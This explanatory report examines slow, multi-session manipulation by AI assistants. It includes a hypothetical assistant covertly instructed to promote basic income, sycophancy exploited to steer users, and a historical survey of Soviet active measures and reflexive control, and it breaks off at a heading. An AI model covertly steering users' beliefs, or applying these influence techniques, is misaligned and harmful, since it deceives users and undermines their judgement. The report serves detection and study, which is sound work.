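# Detecting slow, long-horizon manipulation by persuasive AI systems

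## What slow manipulation by an AI system means

Slow manipulation by an AI system is influence on one person over many conversations, in a consistent direction and through steps that each look ordinary. Suppose someone uses an AI assistant most days for household bills, work emails and recipes. Somebody has instructed the assistant, without the user's knowledge, to add a favourable remark about universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) when money comes up. When the user asks about a mortgage, the assistant gives a sound answer and mentions near the end that a basic income would make the payments easier to plan for. After two years the user has read perhaps a hundred such remarks and has come to support the policy, but cannot recall ever discussing it.

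The case is invented, though current systems could carry it out. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a very similar assistant for a field experiment and told it to mention basic income in passing, at most once in a relevant conversation. They also describe a much cruder public case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Patient, deniable influence is older than chatbots, and the Soviet Union practised it for decades.

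### Persuasion, manipulation and what slowness adds

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, openly or covertly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, and treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. They contrast it with rational persuasion, where the persuader's goal is open and the target can examine the evidence and reject it. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. The broad sense suits measurement better, because surveys taken before and after a conversation measure a change of mind regardless of how it was produced.

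It is harder to define what counts as getting round someone's judgement. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. This fits the basic-income assistant well, but some manipulation seems to be open. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two examples: a teenager who nags for a new phone and a friend who lays on guilt. Neither hides anything, yet most people would call both manipulative. Accounts that equate manipulation with trickery can cover the guilt trip, because it tricks its target into feeling more guilt than the situation warrants, but they don't cover the nagging. Accounts based on pressure don't cover pure misdirection. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed a definition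 with two branches, deception or playing on a supposed weakness. A definition of that kind covers most of the clear cases but doesn't explain what the two branches have in common. This report uses the word in that two-branched sense, to mean influence that gets round a person's judgement, typically by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the *International AI Safety Report* that the boundary remains contested, so anyone who builds a detector for manipulation has to choose where to draw it.

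Manipulation is slow when it extends over many sessions (uninterrupted conversations), keeps pushing in the same direction, and takes steps small enough to pass as normal help. The basic-income assistant meets every condition, and the case would be different if any one were missing. If the company had announced the instruction, the remarks would have been advocacy that the user could discount. If the assistant had praised the policy in spring and criticised it in autumn, it would not have pushed steadily in one direction. If it had made all hundred remarks in one evening, anyone reading the transcript would have noticed the manipulation. The assistant's technique is stealth persuasion, which means arguing for a position, without disclosing it, in conversations about something else. Slow manipulation can also use other techniques, such as always listing one side's sources first.

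In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish "synchronic" risks, which are visible at a single moment, from "diachronic" risks, which build up or appear only through continued use. They give the example of a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. This may reflect curiosity about the subject if it happens in one conversation, but may point to something more serious if it happens across ten weekly sessions, even though the amount of text is about the same. They class persuasion spread across sessions as a longitudinal risk and judge it harder to detect than manipulation within one conversation, the focus of earlier research.

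Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply this point to safety claims in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. A developer who samples a system's replies and finds none unacceptable has learned something about those replies, but very little about how a year of them affects a person. Both papers argue for studying long-run effects, but neither demonstrates that slow manipulation is happening, and Li and colleagues call their central scenario illustrative.

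### What it is easily confused with

Open argument is the easiest related behaviour to distinguish from slow manipulation. An assistant that says it has been set up to promote a policy may change more minds than one that hides this, but its users know its purpose and can argue back.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, is closer to slow manipulation. It can go on for months and strengthen a belief with every exchange. A sycophantic assistant follows the user's existing views, so a socialist and a libertarian who both use it should each grow surer of what they already thought, whereas an assistant with its own target pushes both towards that target. Comparing users who started from opposite positions therefore helps distinguish the two, unless an operator wants to polarise the public, which would produce the same pattern as sycophancy. The two can also work together.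 In a scenario that Li and colleagues offer as a hypothesis to test, agreeable replies keep a user coming back and confiding more, and the system later uses what they confided to steer them towards a concealed objective.

Emotional dependence, meaning how much a person needs the assistant, is separate from what the person believes about a topic such as tax. Bengio and colleagues report that several studies have found that products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, can unintentionally foster psychological dependence. They also expect that people who grow attached to a system and rely on it for advice will be easier for it to influence. Dependence can in this way make slow manipulation easier without being an instance of it.

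A person's outlook can also drift through long use of an assistant without anything pushing for the change. For example, someone may repeatedly ask whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. The assistant answers each time with sympathy and a plausible explanation, and after some months the person finds it harder to consider other explanations, even though both had reasonable goals. Drift may do as much harm as manipulation, and measuring beliefs alone will not distinguish the two. Better evidence is whether the system keeps pushing in the same direction when the user objects or changes the subject. Many changes in outlook are also welcome, since people often consult an assistant to become more confident or better informed.

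### Hard cases

In the first hard case, the assistant makes only true statements, but over two years it reports real findings in favour of a basic income and leaves out equally real findings about the policy's cost. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, analyses the equivalent case between two people. A speaker wants to convince a listener of something she sincerely believes. She deliberately withholds a true fact because he might count it against her view, and he has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey argues that this is manipulation and usually wrong because it fails a "sunlight test", meaning that it cannot work with the listener's understanding and consent.

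Breakey accepts lack of room as a defence for omissions in short exchanges, but not in lengthy or repeated communication, which would include two years of daily conversation. On this account, speakers may still put the stronger evidence first, and they may be one-sided where the listener should expect it, as with a salesperson. One condition of the definition is hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether a model sincerely believes anything. This hardly excuses the assistant, because Breakey does not claim that conduct outside the definition is acceptable. In practice, checking each reply for accuracy cannot rule out slow manipulation.

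A user may find out about the manipulation and not mind. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, says influence may be acceptable when it furthers what the user wants, it is open, and the user knows enough to turn it down. The user's later approval can show at most that the first condition was met. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of subverting a person's reasoning, which occurs whatever the result, from any harm in the outcome. By that distinction, a benign result does not remove the harm in the process. Most philosophers agree that manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target.

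When manipulation is slow, a user who is asked for approval after two years answers with opinions that the assistant helped to form. The approval that would count is what the user would have given when they first opened the app, which is a good reason to record people's views before any influence begins.

An influence may also have no human designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour, such as voting for a particular candidate. It could settle on influences that anyone would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them. Training could shape a language model in a similar way. But dropping intention from the definition of manipulation altogether would make it too broad. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example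 of Daniel, who feels a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. Another person triggers this desire in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, but that person has not manipulated him.

A more promising response is to ask why the influence exists. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* argues that influence can be non-accidental without anyone intending it, if its function is to affect people. By that standard, a model that describes a policy favourably only because its training text did is a source of drift. If an optimisation process kept the habit because it influenced users, the result is slow manipulation, even though no one intended it.

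Who is responsible for the manipulation is a separate question. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to a system based on its designers' aims or its foreseeable effects. The second basis resembles negligence in law. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) rates systems on incentives, intent, covertness and harm rather than giving a single verdict. A product could then score high on incentives and covertness but zero on its makers' intent.

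Finally, the user may have asked to be influenced. Suppose a man who overspends tells his assistant to make him more careful with money without announcing every nudge. He knows the aim, so the individual nudges are not manipulation even when he fails to notice them. But his consent does not cover quietly steering him toward a particular bank's savings account, and it can expire. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals shift over months of use, while most methods for training and evaluating language models assume fixed preferences. If the man no longer wants to be changed and the assistant carries on as before, its help has begun to turn into manipulation.

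### Why current assistants make long influence possible

The most obvious condition for slow manipulation is frequent use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. A general-purpose assistant also talks to the same person about subjects they once took to separate advisers, such as work, shopping and family trouble, and each subject gives it another chance to influence them.

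The second condition is memory across sessions. Li and colleagues distinguish adapting to what the user said earlier in the same conversation, retrieving stored notes about the user, and changing the model's own parameters. Long-term influence does not require changing the parameters. The assistant in the opening example does not even need stored notes, because the model receives the same hidden instruction at the start of every session, which keeps the direction of its influence constant. Stored notes would also let it avoid repeating an argument that had irritated the user, or return to a worry the user mentioned in March.

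The gap between fear and evidence is widest for personalisation, meaning the tailoring of replies to what the system knows or infers about someone. Some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues review find that it adds about three percentage points to persuasive effect, and others find little or no effect. But most research on AI persuasion has tested a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so it provides little evidence about a system that can draw on a year of someone's confidences. Mitchell and colleagues add that people tend to treat chatbots as if they were human, and that memory and personalisation probably strengthen that impression. Few outsiders can notice any of this because, unlike a misleading public post, a private conversation is often visible only to the user and the provider, and even the user may not see the stored profile or the instructions.

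### How an experiment measures a change in belief

Over two years people change their minds for many reasons, from losing a job to reading the news, so a before-and-after comparison of one assistant's users proves little. Comparing heavy users with light users is not much better. If people who talk to an assistant every night are lonelier than others, the assistant may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they already were.

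A randomised experiment avoids both problems by assigning people at random either to receive the influence or to join a control group that does not. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, including in job losses, so a later difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the influence. Simon reports that conversations with AI models moved British participants by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, measured as the difference between those who had the conversations and a control group.

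How to interpret an effect depends on what the control group did. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five messages with a model that had a covert goal, and rated their belief again. The control group flipped through one-sided information cards, so the comparison measures how much more a conversation changes beliefs than one-sided reading does. The same assistant without the hidden instruction is a better control for isolating the instruction's effect. Researchers also need to know about exposure, meaning whether and how often a person received the persuasive content. For example, an assistant instructed to praise a policy whenever money comes up has no effect on someone who asks only about football.

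Studies use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far people's scores typically lie from the average. If answers on a 100-point scale typically lie about 25 points from the average, a shift of 10 points is 0.4 SD. On the five-point scale that Velez and colleagues used, 0.36 SD was roughly half a point.

The evaluation horizon is the time between the first exposure in a test and the last measurement of its effect. It was a single sitting for the belief ratings in the Google DeepMind experiments, but it would have to be two years for the basic-income assistant, and each remark would have a tiny effect. If a hundred remarks contributed equally to a total shift of 0.3 SD in a user's belief, each would account for 0.003 SD, less than a tenth of a point on that 100-point scale. Only measurement can show whether these effects add up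 or fade before the next remark arrives.

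## Active measures and how long they took to expose

Soviet intelligence officers, who called their influence campaigns active measures, assumed that small effects add up. According to Gentry's *Belated Success* (2022), they accepted that some campaigns would fail and that none would work immediately, but they expected large effects over the long run. A single disinformation campaign might take five to seven years.

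Some definitions of "active measures" are broader than others. Godson (2017), in testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, counted both overt and covert techniques, as long as Moscow coordinated them to spread its ideas and undermine those of its democratic adversaries. The US government report *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) limited the term to deceptive operations that try to manipulate what individuals, publics or governments think and do, and treated propaganda separately. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used the term more loosely than either. Schoen and Lamb (2012), in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, call it a catch-all that extended to incitement and assassination. The cases below are all covert or deniable attempts to influence opinion abroad.

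### The tools

A forgery is a fake document that appears to come from the opponent, such as a bogus US Army field manual. A front organisation is a nominally independent group that supports the sponsor's policies. LSE's *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation* gives the World Peace Council as an example. Friendship societies could do similar work. *The USSR-France Society* (2007), a summary of notes by the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin, describes one that gave undercover officers a respectable way to meet diplomats, journalists and scientists.

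An agent of influence promotes a foreign government's line from a position of trust. Some were spies the KGB had placed inside foreign organisations, and others were local recruits. LSE also counts people who did not know that a foreign state was helping them. Planted stories worked best in publications without an obvious Soviet connection. Laszlo Szabo, a Hungarian intelligence officer who defected in 1965, told the US Congress how his service planted stories, in an account quoted in *What’s Old Is New Again*, a study of Cold War disinformation. Officers got an item into "some little paper somewhere" and then arranged for other papers to reprint it, producing what the KGB called an echo effect.

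Gentry cites KGB documents that put active measures output for 1981 alone at 70 books, 4,865 news articles and 1,500 radio and television programmes. Most of it was probably unremarkable, because its producers avoided outlandish claims. Ladislav Bittman, a former deputy head of the Czechoslovak disinformation department, said that he never built a big lie out of nothing, since few people would believe it. He amplified existing grievances, and he targeted people in the middle rather than committed believers or opponents. According to a 1972 KGB dictionary, the purpose was to create a false picture in an enemy's mind so that the enemy would make decisions useful to Moscow, which is close to the theory of reflexive control.

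### Pierre-Charles Pathé's newsletter

Pierre-Charles Pathé was a French journalist, the son of a French film pioneer and an open admirer of the Soviet Union. French authorities accused him of taking money for articles dating back to 1959. The Christian Science Monitor's *Disinformation. Truth is the best defense* dates his career as a paid agent of influence from 1961. He wrote for newspapers and magazines, moved in Parisian society and published a small newsletter, *Synthesis*, which reached 70 per cent of the members of the Chamber of Deputies and 47 per cent of the Senate. The newsletter consistently attacked the United States as an empire that ruled by force and corruption, criticised France for getting too close to Washington, and praised East Germany's economy.

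French counterintelligence came across Pathé by accident. In September 1978 its officers were following Igor Kouznetsov, who worked for the KGB under cover at UNESCO, when he changed from the metro to a bus and then to a taxi before meeting a stranger. They followed the stranger home and spent ten months investigating his background. The Christian Science Monitor's *France the height of international intrigue* describes Pathé's arrest in 1979, just after he had handed Kouznetsov an envelope. Police found 15 years' worth of notebooks in his flat. He helped them fill in the missing KGB names and dates and identify about 50,000 francs in his bank account as Soviet payments, though he called these author's fees. In May 1980 a state security court sentenced him to five years in prison for his work with nine successive KGB officers.

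Time's *Crackdown on Disinformation* reported that the court mostly left his articles unexamined, and that they were mild compared with the usual invective in the French partisan press. A French intelligence officer conceded that the writing alone would not have convicted him. Much of the French parliament had received the articles by post for years, but they were incriminating only when combined with the notebooks and the money. The conviction also alarmed journalists who had foreign contacts of their own, and a hundred of them signed a petition calling the decision a threat to free expression, according to Time.

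Of the cases described here, Pathé's comes closest to slow manipulation. He addressed the same readers for years and pushed them in one direction through pieces that any sincere sympathiser might have written. His readers at least knew they were reading political opinion and could discount it, but they did not know who was paying for it.

### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

Western governments hid their sponsorship too. The Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist intellectuals, began with a conference in West Berlin in 1950 and later ran festivals, seminars and literary magazines, including *Encounter* in London. The CIA paid for much of this and passed the money through private foundations.

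The first public clue came in 1964, when Wright Patman's congressional inquiry into tax-exempt foundations disclosed that the CIA was using a New York foundation as a conduit for funds. The New York Times connected the agency with the Congress for Cultural Freedom in April 1966. Thomas Braden, the former CIA officer who had supervised the programme, confirmed the connection in the Saturday Evening Post in May 1967, seventeen years after the Congress was founded at a conference in Berlin.

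A close reader of *Encounter* would have found little to object to. Many of its contributors were sincere anti-communists who did not know where their fees came from, and many essays had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. The CIA's money helped determine which writers had a well-funded platform, but readers could not have detected this from any single essay.

Western services also used cruder methods. *What's Old Is New Again* describes how the CIA forged documents to discredit socialist candidates in Italy's 1948 election. According to the same study, the two sides should not be treated as equivalent, because the Soviet effort was far larger and aimed to destabilise whole societies, and Western services had no free press to exploit in the East's police states.

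### The AIDS story

On 17 July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB used as an outlet, printed an anonymous letter on its front page. The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, alleged that the US military had developed the germ that causes AIDS at Fort Detrick, its biological research centre in Maryland. The story spread little for two years. On 7 September 1985 the KGB sent a telegram to Bulgarian state security announcing measures to convince people abroad that AIDS came from a secret American weapons experiment. The telegram cited "facts" in the Indian press, meaning the KGB's own letter. On 30 October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* cited the same letter in an article called "Panic in the West", which East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) treats as the public start of the campaign.

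Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Germany, and his wife Lilli then produced a scientific version, arguing that military researchers had built the virus from two others. A brochure containing their study circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare in August and September 1986. It is still unclear how far intelligence officers directed them. *What's Old Is New Again* states that the KGB recruited Segal. Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, who worked through the surviving files for the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, leave the question open and note that Segal always claimed he started on his own initiative. By the end of 1987 the allegation had appeared in more than 80 countries and 30 languages.

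American analysts noticed the campaign by following the story from one outlet to the next. The CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media, had been reading the *Patriot* and then saw the mainstream Soviet press repeat its claim. Other analysts had used the same method long before. A declassified CIA report traced a rumour about the Israeli general staff that began in France in early 1957, spread across the Mediterranean in false intelligence reports, and appeared in print in India and later in a book.

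The US government publicly blamed Moscow in *Soviet Influence Activities* in 1987. That October the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained angrily about the report to Secretary of State George Shultz, and within days the Soviet Union promised to disavow the story. Washington had also threatened to end joint AIDS research that Soviet scientists needed. In 1992 Russia's new foreign intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role. Documentary evidence came later still, when the historian Jordan Baev cited the Bulgarian copy of the 1985 telegram in a 2009 book. The telegram remains the earliest conclusive evidence, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver”* (2020), although the campaign most likely began with the 1983 letter.

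Nobody could have established from the *Patriot* letter alone that the KGB was behind it. In 1983 some gay Americans had already accused their own government of making the virus, so the letter resembled a rumour that people were spreading for their own reasons. The letter added Fort Detrick as the location, and Selvage and Nehring suggest that those two words can be used to trace at least indirect KGB influence on later versions. They have become a less reliable marker because the organisation of the American political extremist Lyndon LaRouche put out a rival theory in which Soviet infiltrators had made the virus at Fort Detrick, and the two sides apparently borrowed from each other.

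### The Olympic letters

American analysts caught one KGB operation within weeks. In the first week of July 1984 the KGB's Washington station posted letters to the Olympic committees of 20 African and Asian countries. The letters, supposedly from the Ku Klux Klan, said that the Los Angeles games were for whites only and threatened to lynch or shoot athletes who came. Eleven days before the opening, the CIA told senior officials that the letters were Soviet forgeries. The US attorney general said so publicly in August. Moscow denied involvement, and none of the threatened athletes withdrew.

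In this case the text did help, because the letters contained mistakes typical of Slavic-language speakers and a hyphen between "Ku" and "Klux" that the Klan did not use. The analysts also had evidence from outside the text. The envelopes carried postmarks from within half an hour's drive of Washington, and Soviet media reported the threats suspiciously fast. The FBI, which watched the Klan closely, also knew that the group had never targeted Asians or taken an interest in the Olympics. *What's Old Is New Again* adds that an American source inside the KGB station probably confirmed the finding, though no public document proves it.

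| Operation | Start | First suspicion or clue | Public proof or attribution | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | 1950 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967, by a former CIA officer |
| Pathé | 1961, or 1959 | September 1978 | 1979 arrest, 1980 conviction | 1979, partial: he admitted the contacts and the money |
| AIDS story | July 1983 | About 1985 | 1987; KGB telegram cited in 2009 | 1992 |
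| Olympic letters | July 1984 | July 1984 | August 1984 | Moscow denied it |

Four cases cannot establish a rule, but there is a plausible reason why the forgeries were exposed first and the opinion writing went undetected longest. Investigators can test who wrote a forged letter by comparing it with other letters. Pathé did write his newsletter, and the writers in *Encounter* did write their essays, so those operations were exposed through money and secret meetings instead.

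### The Active Measures Working Group

Schoen and Lamb find that by 1975 the US government had no organised effort to expose Soviet disinformation, partly because it did not want to disturb its improved relations with Moscow and partly because scandals had discredited the CIA's covert work. That changed in 1981, when Dennis Kux, a State Department official, set up the Active Measures Working Group. It brought together officials from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad. The group had no budget, and its members met at most once a week alongside their other duties.

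The group worked in three steps, which it called report, analyse and publicise. Information Agency offices overseas sent in every suspicious story or document they found. Analysts compared these with the CIA's computerised database of forgeries and with what defectors had told them. The group then published the strongest cases and presented them on tour, briefing foreign intelligence services in the morning and journalists later in the day.

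The analysts first looked at the quality of a suspected forgery, since Soviet forgers, unlike most cranks, were professionals. Next they looked for mistakes, such as an outdated cable numbering system. In 1983 forged embassy cables blamed the United States for the attempt on the life of Pope John Paul II, and one clue was a spelling of "Brasilia" that suggested a translation from Russian. Finally, the analysts asked whom the document would harm and whether it matched Moscow's propaganda at the time.

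Kux insisted on strong evidence after a correspondent of the Soviet news agency TASS criticized the group's analysis in detail at an early press conference. From then on, the group wanted enough evidence for a grand jury indictment before making any public accusation. This caution helped the group avoid a false accusation in 1983, when a faked recording of a conversation between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher appeared. The group called it a fake but refrained from telling a television network that the Soviets had made it. Six months later, the British punk band Crass admitted making it in a recording studio.

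The group's high standards also limited what it said publicly. Kathleen Bailey, who later led the group, recalled that its members often knew a false story was Soviet work but kept quiet because they could not prove it. The group also chose to focus on outright lies that it could expose with unclassified evidence, and left ordinary persuasion alone. A newsletter of slanted opinion like Pathé's would have been a poor fit for that mission. Yet Kux thought the danger was cumulative. In a television interview, he compared active measures to water dripping on a stone, which leaves no mark after a day but a hole after fifteen years.

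### Did the campaigns change opinion?

Gentry argues that Soviet active measures may have worked, but too late to benefit the Soviet Union. Soviet planners wanted to worsen racial tension in the United States, gain influence in its press and universities, and set Americans against one another. He sees much of this in the country today and asks whether the campaigns helped cause it. He uses "backcasting", in which an analyst takes an outcome as given and works out how it could have happened. He acknowledges that the article is speculative and that it generates a theory without testing it.

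Backcasting can show that a Soviet contribution was possible, but not that Americans would be less divided without one, and Gentry accepts that the divisions have many other possible causes. His evidence about Soviet plans also depends heavily on former officers, who had reasons to exaggerate how effective their work had been. One of them, Yuri Bezmenov, said that it took 15 to 20 years to demoralise a country and another two to five to destabilise it. Gentry thinks these periods were too short for the United States. But if the timetable can be extended whenever the predicted collapse doesn't happen, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

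*What's Old Is New Again* argues that Soviet disinformation only magnified divisions that Americans already had. This is closer to Gentry's view than it appears, because Soviet officers meant to magnify divisions, which may do real damage. The two differ over how much this mattered, and neither can show what would have happened without it.

Pathé's case shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. The share of French people who believed that the Soviet Union sincerely wanted peace fell from 58 per cent in 1975 to 24 per cent after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Christian Science Monitor concluded that Soviet foreign policy and Alexander Solzhenitsyn's books about the prison camps had overwhelmed whatever Pathé achieved. That is reasonable, but he may still have slowed the fall or had some effect in the 1960s. His views were fashionable among French intellectuals in those years anyway, so his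 articles could have shaped opinion or simply reflected it.

The AIDS story is the strongest candidate for a lasting effect. Selvage thinks it succeeded beyond its makers' expectations, and the KGB told the Bulgarians in 1987 that it had spread the story widely. But the number of countries and languages a claim reached is weak evidence of how many people believed it because of the KGB. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki later picked up several conspiracy theories about AIDS from the internet, including the Fort Detrick version, and his government delayed effective treatment, which by one estimate caused up to 300,000 additional deaths. Nobody can separate the KGB's share of the influence from that of the other theories Mbeki believed.

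Moscow's growing spending on active measures shows only that Soviet leaders believed they worked, though some officials in the 1980s cited it as proof that they did. KGB officers had a strong incentive to report success, and they had no control group to show what would have happened without the measures.

### The 2016 Twitter campaign

Researchers came closer to a measurement with a modern Russian operation. Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran Twitter accounts whose operators posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of nearly 1,500 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details. The polling company YouGov questioned them in April 2016, in October and again after the vote. The researchers could therefore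 estimate how many Russian posts had reached each person's feed and compare that with changes in that person's answers.

One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the Russian posts. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who had less room to move towards Donald Trump. Posts from American news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

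This is much better evidence than any of the Cold War cases offer, because it links individual people to what they could have seen. It counts heavily against the idea that these tweets swung the election, but is weaker evidence about what prolonged, heavy exposure does to a person. The most exposed one per cent of the sample is about 15 people, too few to reveal anything but a huge effect. The study did not assign exposure at random, and people may not have read every post in their feeds. It also covers a single platform for well under a year, and the accounts were broadcasting to strangers. An assistant that answers one user's questions every day would reach that user far more reliably.

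### The operations nobody found

All the operations described above were exposed, and these are unlikely to be typical. The Working Group picked cases it could prove with public evidence. Counterintelligence officers found Pathé because his handler led them to him, and an agent who met nobody and took no money would have left them much less to find. Archival evidence is also limited. The East German foreign intelligence service destroyed or lost about 90 per cent of its files in 1989 and 1990, including the dossier on the AIDS campaign. Researchers have never had access to the KGB's foreign intelligence archive.

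Later discoveries confirm that the early record was incomplete. The BBC's *KGB spy who rubbed shoulders with French elite for decades* describes Philippe Grumbach, an editor and friend of presidents and film stars, whose secret work is known from Mitrokhin's notes. Cyril Gelibter, writing in L'Express, found that French intelligence had at the time noticed several French agents of Eastern services whose names have recently come out, but had not suspected any of them of treason.

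The cases missing from the record might include the most skilful operations, but they might also include thousands of planted articles that nobody read. Whittle (2015), in *Conquest from Within*, a US Army master's thesis, remarks that active measures are still little known even among Western specialists. He calls this a testament to their effectiveness, but a method that never worked could be just as obscure.

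An undiscovered operation has no discovery date, so the table above cannot include it. If even a few long campaigns remain hidden, the typical delay is longer than the known cases suggest.

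## Reflexive control, or supplying the premises of another's decision

Reflexive control is a Soviet theory of how to lead an opponent to make, of his own accord, a decision someone else has chosen for him. Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist, developed it in the early 1960s at a computer centre of the Soviet defence ministry, where his group wrote algorithms for military decisions. According to Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, Lefebvre's colleagues used game theory to look for decisions that would guarantee a result whatever the enemy did. In 1963 Lefebvre proposed that they simulate the enemy's decisions as well as their own. An officer who can predict what an enemy will decide when given certain information can also ask what information would lead to a different decision.

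Lefebvre defined reflexive control as one enemy transmitting to another "the reasons or bases for making decisions" (quoted in Thomas, 2004, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*). The target reaches his own conclusion, but he reasons from premises the controller has supplied.

### The steps of the method

Lefebvre divided a decision into four parts that a controller can study separately: the target's map of the situation, his goal, his doctrine (the rule he uses to choose an action, given the situation and his goal) and the decision itself. The controller starts by modelling the first three. With a military commander, that means finding out where he thinks the troops are, what he wants to achieve, how he usually fights, and what his habits and weaknesses of character are.

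The controller then studies the target's "filter", a term Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian officer, used in his 1995 writing on the theory. It means the stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience a commander uses to separate true reports from false ones and useful reports from useless ones. According to the theory, every filter has a weak link, such as a source the commander never questions. The controller finds this weak link and uses it to send information that makes the decision he wants look like the sensible one.

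Thomas describes a Cold War deception that followed these steps. Soviet planners wanted Western scientists to waste time and money copying a technology that did not exist. They knew that foreign military attachés went to Soviet parades, one of the few places they could legally see the weapons, and reported on them in detail. So the army paraded fake intercontinental missiles with outsize warheads and prepared more false evidence for any intelligence service that investigated. An attaché might have discounted a Soviet claim about the missiles, but he trusted what he saw himself. Thomas gives no figure for the time or money wasted.

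Lefebvre also had a notation for this, which Chotikul reproduces. He wrote a conflict as a sum, T + Qx + Py, where T is the real situation and the other two terms are what the players x and y have in mind. Ty is the situation as y sees it, and Tyx is x's version of y's view. If x is the controller, the basic move is

Tyx → Ty

In words, x works out the picture he wants y to have and then gets y to adopt it. Goals, doctrines and finished decisions can take the place of T. A bluff targets Txy, y's idea of what x sees. The notation shows who believes what about whom, but x must find out by other means what to send and whether y will accept it.

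Major General M. D. Ionov turned the theory into a checklist for commanders. He began writing about it in the 1970s, when, as Kamphuis (2018) notes, officers had to call it "control of the enemy" because the official vocabulary did not yet include the term. Ionov listed four methods:

- **Power pressure** covers threats, ultimatums and shows of force. One variant is to hand authority to an irresponsible person, so that the enemy fears a rash act.
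- **False information about the situation** includes dummy installations and documents "lost" on purpose.
- **Influencing the decision-making algorithm** means changing how the enemy decides, for example by publishing a distorted doctrine or by repeating routine manoeuvres until he learns to ignore them.
- **Altering the time for a decision** usually means a sudden attack that forces a hasty choice.

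Pressuring or rushing someone into a decision does not require a false statement. Ionov also saw how closely reflexive control resembled advertising, and one of the techniques he recognised was to "sell the holes, not the drill".

### Degrees of reflexion

Leonenko ranked opponents by how far each allows for the other's thinking. Side A has degree 0 if it acts without regard to side B. It has degree 1 if it models B but assumes that B ignores A. It has degree 2 if B has degree 1 and A allows for that, and so on.

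Suppose A has to get a convoy across a river that B guards. The river has a near bridge and a far bridge, and B's only company of soldiers has its barracks beside the far one. At degree 0, A takes the near bridge because it is closer. At degree 1, A takes the near bridge because it expects B's soldiers to stay at their barracks. But B may also be at degree 1, in which case it assumes that A will take the near bridge without considering B, and moves its soldiers there. At degree 2, A foresees this and takes the far bridge.

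| A's degree | A's choice | If B's soldiers stay at the barracks | If B moves them to the near bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near bridge | A crosses | B stops A |
| 1 | Near bridge | A crosses | B stops A |
| 2 | Far bridge | B stops A | A crosses |

So far A has only predicted B's behaviour. Control begins when A gives B a reason to move, for instance by repairing the road to the near bridge where B can see it. B concludes that A will cross there and leaves the far bridge empty.

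A benefits from estimating B's degree correctly, whether it is high or low. Thomas writes that the side with the highest degree has the best chance of winning, but in the example, A at degree 2 drives straight into the barracks if B has given A no thought at all. Overrating an opponent can do as much harm as underrating one, the mistake Chotikul warns against.

### Lying, argument and perception management

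Reflexive control is a plan to produce a decision, and the plan may use lies, threats or accurate information. Martínez Pontijas (2020), in *Reflexive Control*, describes it as much more than disinformation. In the bridge example, the road repairs are real, and A never says anything false about them.

Reflexive control is harder to separate from argument, because someone who argues also supplies grounds for a decision. But someone arguing openly states the conclusion, whereas a controller, according to Thomas, keeps the wanted decision strictly secret. The controller also chooses the grounds for where they will lead, whether or not he believes them. Secrecy makes reflexive control a form of manipulation, and it is a better dividing line than Leonenko's added condition that the decision should be unfavourable to the target. Thomas's definition covers partners as well as opponents, and a partner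 might lose nothing by the decision.

The closest American equivalent of reflexive control is the military term "perception management". Thomas distinguishes the two mainly as controlling a subject versus managing one, which is a thin distinction without an example. A government that wants to look strong abroad is managing perceptions, but it is attempting reflexive control if it wants a particular minister to cancel a particular exercise and chooses what he hears based on a model of how he decides.

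### How true statements can serve it
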